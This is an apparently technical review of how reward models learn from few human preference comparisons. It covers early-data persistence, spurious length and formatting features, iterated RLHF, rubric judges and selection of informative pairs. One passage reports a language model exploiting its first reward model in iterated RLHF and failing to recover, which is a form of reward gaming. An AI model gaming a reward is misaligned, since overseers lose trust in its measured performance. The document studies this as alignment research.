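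In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after nearly a million more data points. In a second experiment, they trained a fresh network on data that another failing robot had collected. The fresh network learned quickly, so the problem was in the failing robot's network, not its data. Periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the data raised the average score on a set of control tasks from 484 to 607.

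A team that makes dozens of passes over its first hundred comparisons and then continues training from that model faces a milder version of the risk seen in the robot's network. The risk is milder because nobody makes 100,000 updates on a hundred comparisons, and because the robot's network learned partly from its own predictions, which can reinforce an error, whereas a reward model's labels are fixed.

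Larger models may recover better from early errors. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks first on randomly labelled pictures and then on mostly correct labels. Narrow networks never caught up with those that had started on correct labels. In wide networks the gap nearly vanished, and the new task used largely different units.

They also trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English worse than models that had started with English. But the English-first models had seen about twice as much English, so the comparison isolates the effect of order only if the extra English made no difference. Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge.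 They attribute the effect to models being too small for their data, whereas a reward model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity for a hundred comparisons.

### Spurious features that stay

Order could also matter within a single run, if a spurious feature learned early persists after the network has learned a better one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested this in *Complexity Matters* using lists of bits. In one experiment, the label depended on whether ten of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A simpler pattern in four other bits agreed with the label with probability λ. A small two-layer network learned the simpler pattern first and the correct one later.

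To check what the network still represented, the team retrained its last layer to predict the spurious pattern. At λ = 0.9, the pattern remained easy to decode, and the weights on it stayed large long after the network had learned the intended feature. At λ ≈ 0.6, both declined as the network learned the intended feature.

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much a spurious feature slows the learning of the intended one. Once the network has fully learned a spurious feature that agrees with the label a fraction λ of the time, the intended feature's updates shrink to 4λ(1 − λ) times their normal size. At λ = 0.9, that is 36%. Length agrees with the label 59.6% of the time in the Stack data, which gives 96%, so by this calculation it barely slows learning. The calculation assumes that the intended feature always predicts the label, which no feature does in preference data.

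The spurious feature's survival at λ = 0.9 isn't necessarily an effect of order, because the correlation is present throughout training. Let γc be the intended feature's contribution to the score and γs the spurious feature's. The loss is then

−λ log σ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log σ(γc − γs)

If γc is zero, the best value of γs is the log-odds of λ, or 2.20 at λ = 0.9. As γc grows, the best γs falls, but only towards half the log-odds, or 1.10. A network that had learned the intended feature first would therefore still lower its loss by adding the spurious one.

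Training history has a lasting effect on individual neurons. Qiu and colleagues found that the network divides into two groups of neurons, one for the spurious feature and one for the intended feature, and that neurons in the spurious group almost never switch. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that these neurons get no gradient from the intended feature late in training. A small network could therefore run out of neurons for the intended feature.

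This division also explains why retraining only the last layer helps even though the network still represents both features. If different neurons represent each feature, the last layer can reduce the weights on one group without affecting the other. Qiu and colleagues saw this when they retrained on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, and a small amount of such data gave the largest improvement.

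*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit of retraining a classifier's last layer on photographs of birds, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary classifier was right only 68.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Retraining its last layer on a balanced set raised this to 91.1%. A method that used background labels throughout training reached 90.6%, and retraining its last layer didn't improve the result. Ordinary training had therefore learned equally useful features for recognising the birds, but the original last layer gave them too little weight. The results were similar for text classifiers built on BERT.

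A reward model's output layer is also linear, so the same repair should be possible. A team can balance comparisons by length without new labels. The repair can't add a feature that the network doesn't represent, and the team has to know which spurious feature to balance. But if a reward model relies too much on length because of its last layer, a modest set of balanced comparisons may be enough to correct it.

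### Order effects in preference training

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) compared training orders directly in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They divided a preference dataset into nine sources and trained language models on one source at a time with a relative of DPO, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. In theory, if training reaches the exact optimum at every stage, each source adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of a response, so the order of the sources shouldn't affect the final model.

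Real training stops short of the optimum, so the team tried three orders on four base models. For each held-out pair, they measured how much more probable the preferred response was than the rejected one. Changing the order shifted these gaps by at most twice as much as repeating the same order with a different random seed. This is good evidence against large order effects, but an average over all pairs could hide a change in how much the models rely on one feature, such as length. The result also comes from language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

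When order matters, the latest data may have more influence. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. After the second stage, the model's margin had increased on only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs, and the decreases were concentrated among pairs it had previously ranked with confidence. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports a similar recency effect in reinforcement learning on logic problems, where models retained the skills they had practised last. It attributes this to the fact that no later update overwrites the final ones. That explanation applies to any training by gradient descent, but solving logic problems is very different from learning a reward.

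*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to the question, trained reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. It built four stages of increasing difficulty. For the easiest pairs, a language model wrote one response when told to be good and the other when told to be bad. The hardest pairs were two ordinary responses that a larger model had judged. The study then used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4o judged how often that model's responses beat the base model's.

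| Order of the stages | Gemma 2B: harmlessness, helpfulness, summaries | Llama-3-8B: harmlessness, helpfulness, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92%, 93%, 88% | 93%, 95%, 92% |
| Shuffled | 85%, 85%, 82% | 86%, 87%, 85% |
| Hard to easy | 82%, 81%, 75% | 80%, 82%, 81% |

Reversing the order lowered scores by 10 to 13 points. Repeated runs in the team's main experiments had standard deviations of at most 4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Lin and colleagues think that easy pairs prepare a reward model for hard ones, which would make the drop a lasting effect of early data.

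A recency effect would produce the same table. The best order ends on pairs of ordinary responses, which most resemble what the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning, while the worst ends on pairs of deliberately good and bad responses, which resemble it least. "Shuffled" here means that whole stages changed places, so the table doesn't cover the usual practice of mixing all the comparisons together. Reinforcement learning may also have magnified small differences between the reward models.

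### When the reward model chooses the next comparisons

An early error can also persist by shaping the data that arrives later, as with the simulated robots. Developers often collect comparisons in rounds. They train a reward model on the first round, use it to select responses or to train the language model, and then ask people to compare the new responses. If an early error makes the new responses all alike in some respect, people can't correct it by comparing them.

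The reward model learned a weight of 0.41 for lists because responses with lists won 60 of 100 comparisons by chance. Suppose that half of all candidate responses contain a list, and that the other features have so little weight that a response with a list always scores higher than one without. The team then collects another 1,000 comparisons, and people still don't care about lists.

1. If the team compares two random responses to each prompt, 500 of the new pairs contain exactly one list. The list wins about 250 of them, which brings its record to 310 wins in 600. The weight falls to 0.07.
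2. If the team generates eight responses per prompt and compares the two with the highest scores, a pair contains exactly one list only when seven of the eight responses have none. The probability of that is 8/256, so it happens about 31 times. The record becomes about 76 wins in 131, and the weight only falls to 0.31.

The second dataset is as large as the first, but nearly all of its pairs compare one list with another, so they don't change the weight.

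Collecting data this way can also expose an error. If a reward model overrates length, the language model will write longer and longer answers, and people will compare some that are far too long with somewhat shorter ones. Their choices are direct evidence against the error. This is presumably why labelling the latest behaviour helped the robots in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. New responses can expose the error only if they still differ in the feature that the reward model has misjudged.

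Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model labelled pairs of its answers in place of people. The team then trained a new reward model, starting from the same base model each time, and used it to train the language model.

The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original weights each time. The gap between the learned reward and the stand-in's reward shrank from round to round, with little improvement after the third, so the loop mostly corrected the reward model's errors. But when the language model continued from its previous weights, it often failed to recover from having exploited the first reward model, even after that reward model had been replaced. In one such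 version, its average score from the stand-in stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that a trait grew stronger over repeated rounds of DPO on a model's own output when each round continued from the previous model. This growth disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model.

In two other studies, a fixed reward model labelled new responses in each round, so its errors became the labels for the next round and nothing corrected them. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO with fresh responses in each round amplified formatting biases more than DPO on a fixed dataset, even with the same number of calls to the reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports that repeated rounds also amplified length bias.

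Wolf and colleagues' simulation is more complete, but it treats the stand-in's preferences as the truth. If people choose longer answers for poor reasons, every new round of labels will repeat the confound. The simulation's reward models also had only 70 and 160 million parameters, and its first round already used 1,000 prompts.

### A direct test of order

No published study seems to have trained a reward model on the same comparisons in different orders and measured its reliance on length or formatting from the hundredth comparison onwards. Lin and colleagues come closest, but they measured the quality of the resulting language model, and only at the end.

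Researchers could test whether early errors persist inexpensively, by training three reward models on the same 10,000 comparisons from one source, including a hundred selected so that the longer answer wins 80. The hundred would come at the start for the first model, at the end for the second, and at random positions for the third. Each update would use 16 comparisons, so that the hundred don't all fall in one batch. The researchers would save each model after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and test every saved copy on pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

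Repeating each order with different random seeds would show how much of any final difference is due to chance. If the preference for padded answers varies by 4 points between repeats, detecting a 5-point difference between two orders would take about ten runs of each.

Many training schedules start and end with a very low learning rate, which reduces the influence of the first and last comparisons. The main runs should therefore use a constant rate, and a second set should use the usual schedule to show what happens in practice.

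If the model trained on the selected hundred first ended up with the strongest preference for padding, early comparisons would need much more careful checking than later ones. If the model trained on them last did, the final batch would need the closer checking instead. Further runs could train on the selected hundred, discard the model, and start again from the base model on all 10,000 comparisons in random order. Comparing these with runs that continue from the old model would show whether restarting is worth the extra compute.

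## Methods for learning more from few comparisons

A team with only a hundred comparisons often can't wait for ten thousand more to dilute its errors, so it has to learn more from the ones it has. The methods for this rest on different guesses about what limits learning. The examples may be too similar, the pairs may not answer the right questions, or a hundred labels may be a poor way to teach what a language model already knows. If a guess is right, the matching method should clearly beat ordinary training on the same labels. Comparing the two therefore tests the guess, although some published baselines are too weak for the comparison to show much.

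### Seventy comparisons and a list of criteria

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, trained no network at all. They gave a language model a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and had it judge which of two answers was better. The comparisons serve only to write the list. Their method, known as Auto-Rubric, works like this:

1. A language model (Qwen3-32B) reads one comparison, including the label, and writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better.
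2. The model judges the same two answers by these criteria. If it picks the preferred answer, the criteria go into a pool.
3. If it picks the other answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On a human-labelled dataset, the first drafts reproduced 86.1% of the labels and the revised versions 95.8%.
4. After every ten comparisons, a program selects a small set of criteria from the pool that overlap as little as possible.
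5. When new criteria stop adding anything, the model sorts the remaining ones into five themes, each with specific checks.

For step 4, the program turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. With m vectors as the columns of a matrix E, it looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)), with ε = 0.5

A single criterion of length 1 has a coding rate of 0.80. A second one at a right angle to it raises the rate to 1.10, while an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, a copy of either lowers the rate to 1.07. The process ended after seven batches, or 70 comparisons, with about 60 criteria. It stops when new criteria resemble old ones, even if accuracy is still rising. The stopping point also depends on ε, so the figure of 70 comparisons partly reflects the choice of settings.

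The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most questions have four candidate answers and guessing scores about 25%. The hand-written prompt comes from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard and uses no comparisons.

| Judge | No criteria | Five example comparisons | Hand-written prompt | Rubric from 70 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | – | – | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
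| Qwen3-14B | 76.3% | 74.9% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with no comparisons and no criteria. With either the hand-written prompt or the learned rubric, it beat a Skywork reward model built on the same base model, which scored 78.2% after training on 26 million comparisons. Xie and colleagues present the learned rubric's result as a 370,000-fold saving in data. The learned rubric's lead over the hand-written prompt is a better estimate of what the 70 comparisons contributed. Averaged over four benchmarks, that lead ranged from 0.8 to 3.3 points across the six judges that the team tried with both.

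The Llama row supports the same conclusion. A rubric can't supply skills the judge lacks, and Llama-3.1-8B gained less than two points from it. A Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5%, so this base model could learn to judge well, but it needed millions of comparisons.

The 70 labels carry at most 70 bits of information, about as much as nine characters of plain text, because each label is a choice between two options. The rubric runs to hundreds of words, so nearly all of its content must come from the model that wrote it and the answers that model was given. Its five themes are factual accuracy, following instructions, clarity, coverage and consistency with the context, and most people could have listed them without seeing any comparisons. Across five runs of the whole procedure with different comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only about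 0.4 points. We would expect this if the comparisons mostly elicit criteria the judge model had already learned. Running the procedure on flipped labels would test this explanation more directly.

A rubric can still contain a spurious feature. Removing the clarity theme lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, more than removing any other theme, and one of its checks is for headings, numbered steps or bullets. The theme also requires concise wording, which may partly offset the formatting check. Anyone who thinks labelers overrate lists can at least find the formatting check and delete it, which is impossible with a network's weights.

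Xie and colleagues also tested the rubric on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. On the chat questions there, Qwen3-32B was right 37.0% of the time without the rubric and 50.9% with it. The rubric removed the judge's clear preference for the better-looking wrong answer, but left it about as accurate as guessing. The team then trained a chatbot on data labeled by the rubric-guided judge. Correcting for style raised this chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered that of a chatbot trained on Skywork's labels from 55.1% to 50.3%. The Skywork figures come from another team's paper, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

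### Borrowed rubrics and home-made ones

Other rubric methods train a model to write a new rubric for each pair of answers. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 235-billion-parameter teacher model analysed the two answers in each comparison, quoted the passages that mattered and condensed the differences into a few rules. *CDRRM* kept the rules only if a judge that followed them reproduced the label. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to write such rules.

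Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples and 86.0% with 12,000. When the team also trained the judge that applies the rules, its accuracy improved up to about 3,000 examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. Every training example includes several sentences from a much larger model, and the small model may be learning mainly to imitate them. We therefore can't conclude from these plateaus that a thousand human labels contain everything worth knowing about preferences. We also can't infer how well a hundred examples would do, because 1,000 was the smallest size tested.

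The quality of the rules mattered much more than their number. The same 8B model reached 76.4% without rules, 79.0% with rules the teacher wrote in a single step, and 85.8% when the teacher first compared the answers in detail. In one example, a user wanted an executive summary of a company. One answer was a single complete sentence, and the other was a long formatted report that broke off partway through. Without rules, the judge praised the report as comprehensive. The trained model wrote a rule that the summary must not be cut off, and the judge then chose the short answer. The model reads both answers before it writes its rules, so it does much of the judging itself.

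When no larger model is available to write rubrics, a judge's own base model can write them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first trained two 8B judges on 5,000 comparisons, then gave each one rubrics written by its base model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the judge based on Tulu 3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the one based on Qwen3. To find out why, they generated five rubrics for each of 300 hard RM-Bench pairs and had GPT-5 rate the rubrics.

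| Rubric | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Own, picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Own, rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Own, rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric is evidently worse than none. But the ratings depended partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which gave the good rubrics an advantage that isn't available when the label is unknown.

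C2 learns to tell good rubrics from bad ones using only comparisons. For each comparison, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the program measures how far each one moves the model's judgement towards or away from the label. The most helpful and the most misleading rubric are used to train both the model that writes rubrics and the judge, which learns to ignore bad ones. This raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B, without any of this training, raised them to 70.4% and 78.4%. For Tulu 3, the weaker judge, the gain from the larger model's rubrics was almost five times the gain from training with C2 on 5,000 labels.

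### More examples from the same labels

A team with too few examples can try to generate more. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, had a language model judge each labelled comparison many times, with different prompts and random seeds, and explain its choice each time. They used the label to mark each judgement correct or incorrect, then paired every correct judgement with every incorrect one, so two correct and three incorrect judgements yield six training pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs in which the model wrote both judgements confidently.

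The team used 3,000 comparisons, which counts as "few-shot" only by the standards of the field. The method's accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, against 61.2% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. The baseline is suspiciously weak, because on two other test sets it scored 46.7% and 44.2%, worse than guessing, while the same language model with no preference training scored 62.9% and 66.4%.

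The ablations are also odd. The full method reached 83.9%, but removing the weights lowered this to 66.2% and removing the repeated judgements lowered it to 67.9%, both below the Bradley-Terry model's 68.5%. It is hard to see why weighting the training pairs differently would add almost 18 points. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Extra judgements don't add information about what people want, and they may reinforce a confound. If the longer answer is labelled as the preferred one, a judgement in its favour that cites its detail counts as correct, and so does the reasoning. The paper reports only accuracy, so we can't tell whether this happened.

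Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new examples without writing any text. Their method, LENS, takes the internal state of a frozen language model at the end of each answer. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress this state to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces a new internal state, which stands in for a new answer. Each synthetic state keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it came from. A small reward network trains on the real and synthetic pairs together.

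This is one of the few language experiments with a result at exactly a hundred comparisons. Tao and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses and scored its picks with a larger "gold" reward model. Expanding a hundred comparisons fourfold with synthetic pairs raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real comparisons gave 1.43 without expansion and 1.94 with it. The synthetic pairs help, but much less than real ones would.

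Adding noise directly to the full internal state didn't work (1.32 after a fourfold expansion of the 1,000), so the compression step matters. The noisy copies probably help by teaching the reward network to give similar scores to answers with similar internal states, which should limit overfitting. But they can't reveal which properties of the original answers were relevant. If answers with lists won 60 of the first hundred comparisons by luck, the noisy copies will mostly repeat that pattern. The paper's guarantee of a lower error applies only above a minimum dataset size, which depends on an unspecified constant. A gold model's score doesn't distinguish better judgement from a shared bias towards longer answers, and the team didn't test for the difference.

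### Answers to the wrong question

Instead of copying the link between surface features and labels, a team can create examples that break it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did this by combining answers from different prompts. Take one prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and add the two answers from each of two other prompts. The six answers form 15 pairs:

- One is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
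- Eight contain one answer to the prompt and one off-topic answer. The answer to the prompt wins, even if it was the rejected one originally.
- Six contain two off-topic answers, and count as ties.

Suppose that one answer is longer in every pair and that the longer one wins 59.6% of the original comparisons. In the eight mixed pairs, both sides contain preferred and rejected answers equally often, so length has no average advantage. In the linear model from the theory section, the average difference in length across all 15 pairs falls from 0.192 to 0.013, and the first update for length shrinks in proportion. The ties also reduce the weight at convergence. Once the model can predict the mixed pairs from relevance, the weight on length depends on the original comparisons and the ties, with six ties for each original comparison. The effective win rate is (0.596 + 6 × 0.5) / 7 = 51.4%, which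 gives a weight of 0.055 instead of 0.39.

The experiment used Gemma-2-9B as the base model and started from 700,000 comparisons. To limit the number of new pairs, the team kept only those whose outcome the ordinary reward model had predicted badly. This left 2.4 million examples in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. On the difficult chat questions it rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but on reasoning it fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

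Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why performance there didn't improve, but not why it got worse. More likely, the ties penalise every property that a reader can recognise without the prompt, including valid arithmetic and working code as well as length.

Unlike the previous two methods, this one was tested directly for spurious features. When each reward model picked the best of eight answers, the ordinary model's picks averaged 3,072 characters and the new model's averaged 1,770. The new model's picks also won slightly more often against GPT-4 (53.2% compared with 50.1%). The team then planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of the preferred answers and retrained both models. When they added the phrase to new answers at random, the ordinary model favoured answers containing it more strongly than the new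 one did.

Leaving out the ties hardly changed the results, although, judging by the linear model, they should matter most at convergence. The filter may be the reason, because it keeps pairs in which the ordinary model scores a long off-topic answer above a short relevant one, and training on those pairs directly counteracts the preference for length.

A hundred comparisons would yield 1,400 extra pairs in this way, without further labelling. These pairs should dilute coincidences in surface features much as they dilute the advantage of length. Evidence about which of two relevant answers is correct would still come only from the original hundred labels. Nobody seems to have tried the method with only a hundred comparisons.

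### What makes a comparison informative

Language models can write thousands of answers cheaply, while people can judge only a few of them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore looked for the pairs most worth labelling. They used Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons can determine the weights in a Bradley-Terry model. For a single feature, one comparison contributes

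(Δf)² × p(1 − p)

where Δf is the difference in the feature between the two answers and p is the probability that the first one wins. The variance of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the total.

A larger difference between the answers increases the first factor but reduces the second, because the outcome becomes more predictable, so the best pairs have a moderate difference. If only one feature matters, the product of the two factors is largest at a score gap of 2.4, where the better answer has a 92% chance of winning. At a gap of 1 or 5, a comparison contributes less than half as much.

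With several features, the information becomes a matrix, and the effects of features that vary together are harder to separate. Suppose that in each of a hundred comparisons exactly one answer has a factual error, and that labelers ignore length and choose the correct answer 95% of the time. We can compare two ways of choosing the pairs.

In the first set, the correct answer is also the longer one in 90 of the hundred pairs. The average difference is 0.9 in correctness and 0.72 in length, so the first update gives length 80% as much weight as correctness, even though no labeler cares about length. Only the ten pairs in which the correct answer is shorter can correct this. In the second set, both answers in every pair have the same length, so length gets no update and every label counts towards correctness.

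Before training, p is ½ everywhere, so the hundred matched pairs provide 100 × ¼ = 25 units of Fisher information about correctness. In the first set, length and correctness have a correlation of 0.8, which leaves 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 9 units. A hundred comparisons from that set therefore teach the model as much about correctness as 36 matched ones.

Pairs matched for length can't correct a length preference that the model inherited from its base model. A balanced set, in which the correct answer is longer in exactly half the pairs, gives the same 25 units of information about correctness and another 25 about length. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The balanced set scores highest of the three by this rule, while the matched set scores zero because it contains no information about length.

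The team trained a small reward network on the internal states of language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using labels from a gold reward model. They compared eight rules for selecting comparisons, adding between 125 and 1,000 at a time and retraining after each batch. D-optimal selection and a variant that takes earlier comparisons into account did best on both datasets, and smaller batches worked better. Selecting the pairs with the most uncertain predictions gave less stable results. The team measured how well the reward model ranked answers and chose the best one, but not how much it relied on answer length.

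The rule needs a reward model to estimate p and identify which features differ, but no trained model exists before the first batch. The estimated chances are then all close to 50%, so the rule can only select pairs that differ in varied ways. Later, the model's mistakes can distort the selection. If it wrongly gives a longer answer a 95% chance of winning, the factor p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.05, which makes the rule less likely to select the pair that could correct the model. A large difference in length partly offsets this drop in D-optimal selection, but not in a rule based on uncertainty alone.

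*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyzes a different choice, how many answers to generate before forming a pair. A common recipe is to generate N answers to a prompt and compare the best with a random one of the others. In a simplified version, where the rejected answer is an independent draw, the learned score is roughly (N − 1) × ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of answers that are no better than this one. With N = 2, the scores of an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median differ by 0.59, which means a 64% chance that the better one wins. With N = 8, the difference is 4.1 and the chance is 98%.

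These wider margins make each label more informative but reduce connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link answers of different quality. With N = 2, both answers are below the median in a quarter of the pairs. With N = 8, this happens in only 1 of 256 pairs, so the reward model hardly ever learns which of two below-median answers is better.

The paper recommends using a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck. A team with a hundred labels should therefore favour a larger N. However, the theory assumes that someone can always identify the best answer, and reading eight answers is much more work than reading two. To widen the margin between answers that the model will later have to tell apart, the paper also recommends generating more answers whose quality lies between theirs.

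### Easy pairs first

A team with a fixed set of comparisons can still choose the order in which the model trains on them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, going from easy to hard worked best. Starting with easy comparisons could explain this result, but so could a recency effect, in which the last comparisons have more influence on the model. Ending every run with the same mix of easy and hard comparisons would separate the two explanations.

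There is a good statistical case for starting with easy pairs. If a feature predicts the preferred response in 80% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, its expected lead over chance reaches two standard errors after about 7 easy comparisons, compared with about 96 hard ones. A model that starts with easy pairs should therefore learn fewer coincidental patterns.

A pair may be easy because a surface feature reveals which answer was preferred. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied were confidently right mostly on comparisons in which the longer answer had won. Lin and colleagues' easiest pairs are much like those in RLCD, where the longer answer won 63.1% of the time, more often than in the other two datasets that Singhal and colleagues tested. Starting with such pairs could teach a reward model to favor longer answers before it learns to judge correctness, which a curriculum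 should prevent.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, tested whether clear pairs are better training data, though not whether they should come first. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under the language model before DPO and kept the pairs with a large gap between the two answers, whichever answer had the higher average. GPT-4's quality scores for the two answers also tended to be further apart in these pairs.

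Training one Llama model on a filtered 31% of a 64,000-comparison dataset, instead of the full dataset, raised its score on MT-Bench, a chatbot test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 7.40 to 7.80. A Mistral model improved at most from 6.96 to 7.13, with 70% of the data, and stricter filtering brought almost no gain. Diwan and colleagues did not compare the filtered sets with random subsets of the same size, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. Their smallest set still contained more than 13,000 comparisons.

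Neither experiment measured reliance on length or formatting, so it is unclear whether easy pairs teach the intended feature or a shortcut. A team can check for a length shortcut before training by counting how often the longer answer wins among its easiest comparisons. If it wins much more often there than in the rest of the data, the team can start with pairs that have answers of similar length and are easy for another reason, such as unanimous agreement among labelers. With only a hundred comparisons, the order may not matter, because a single update can include them all.
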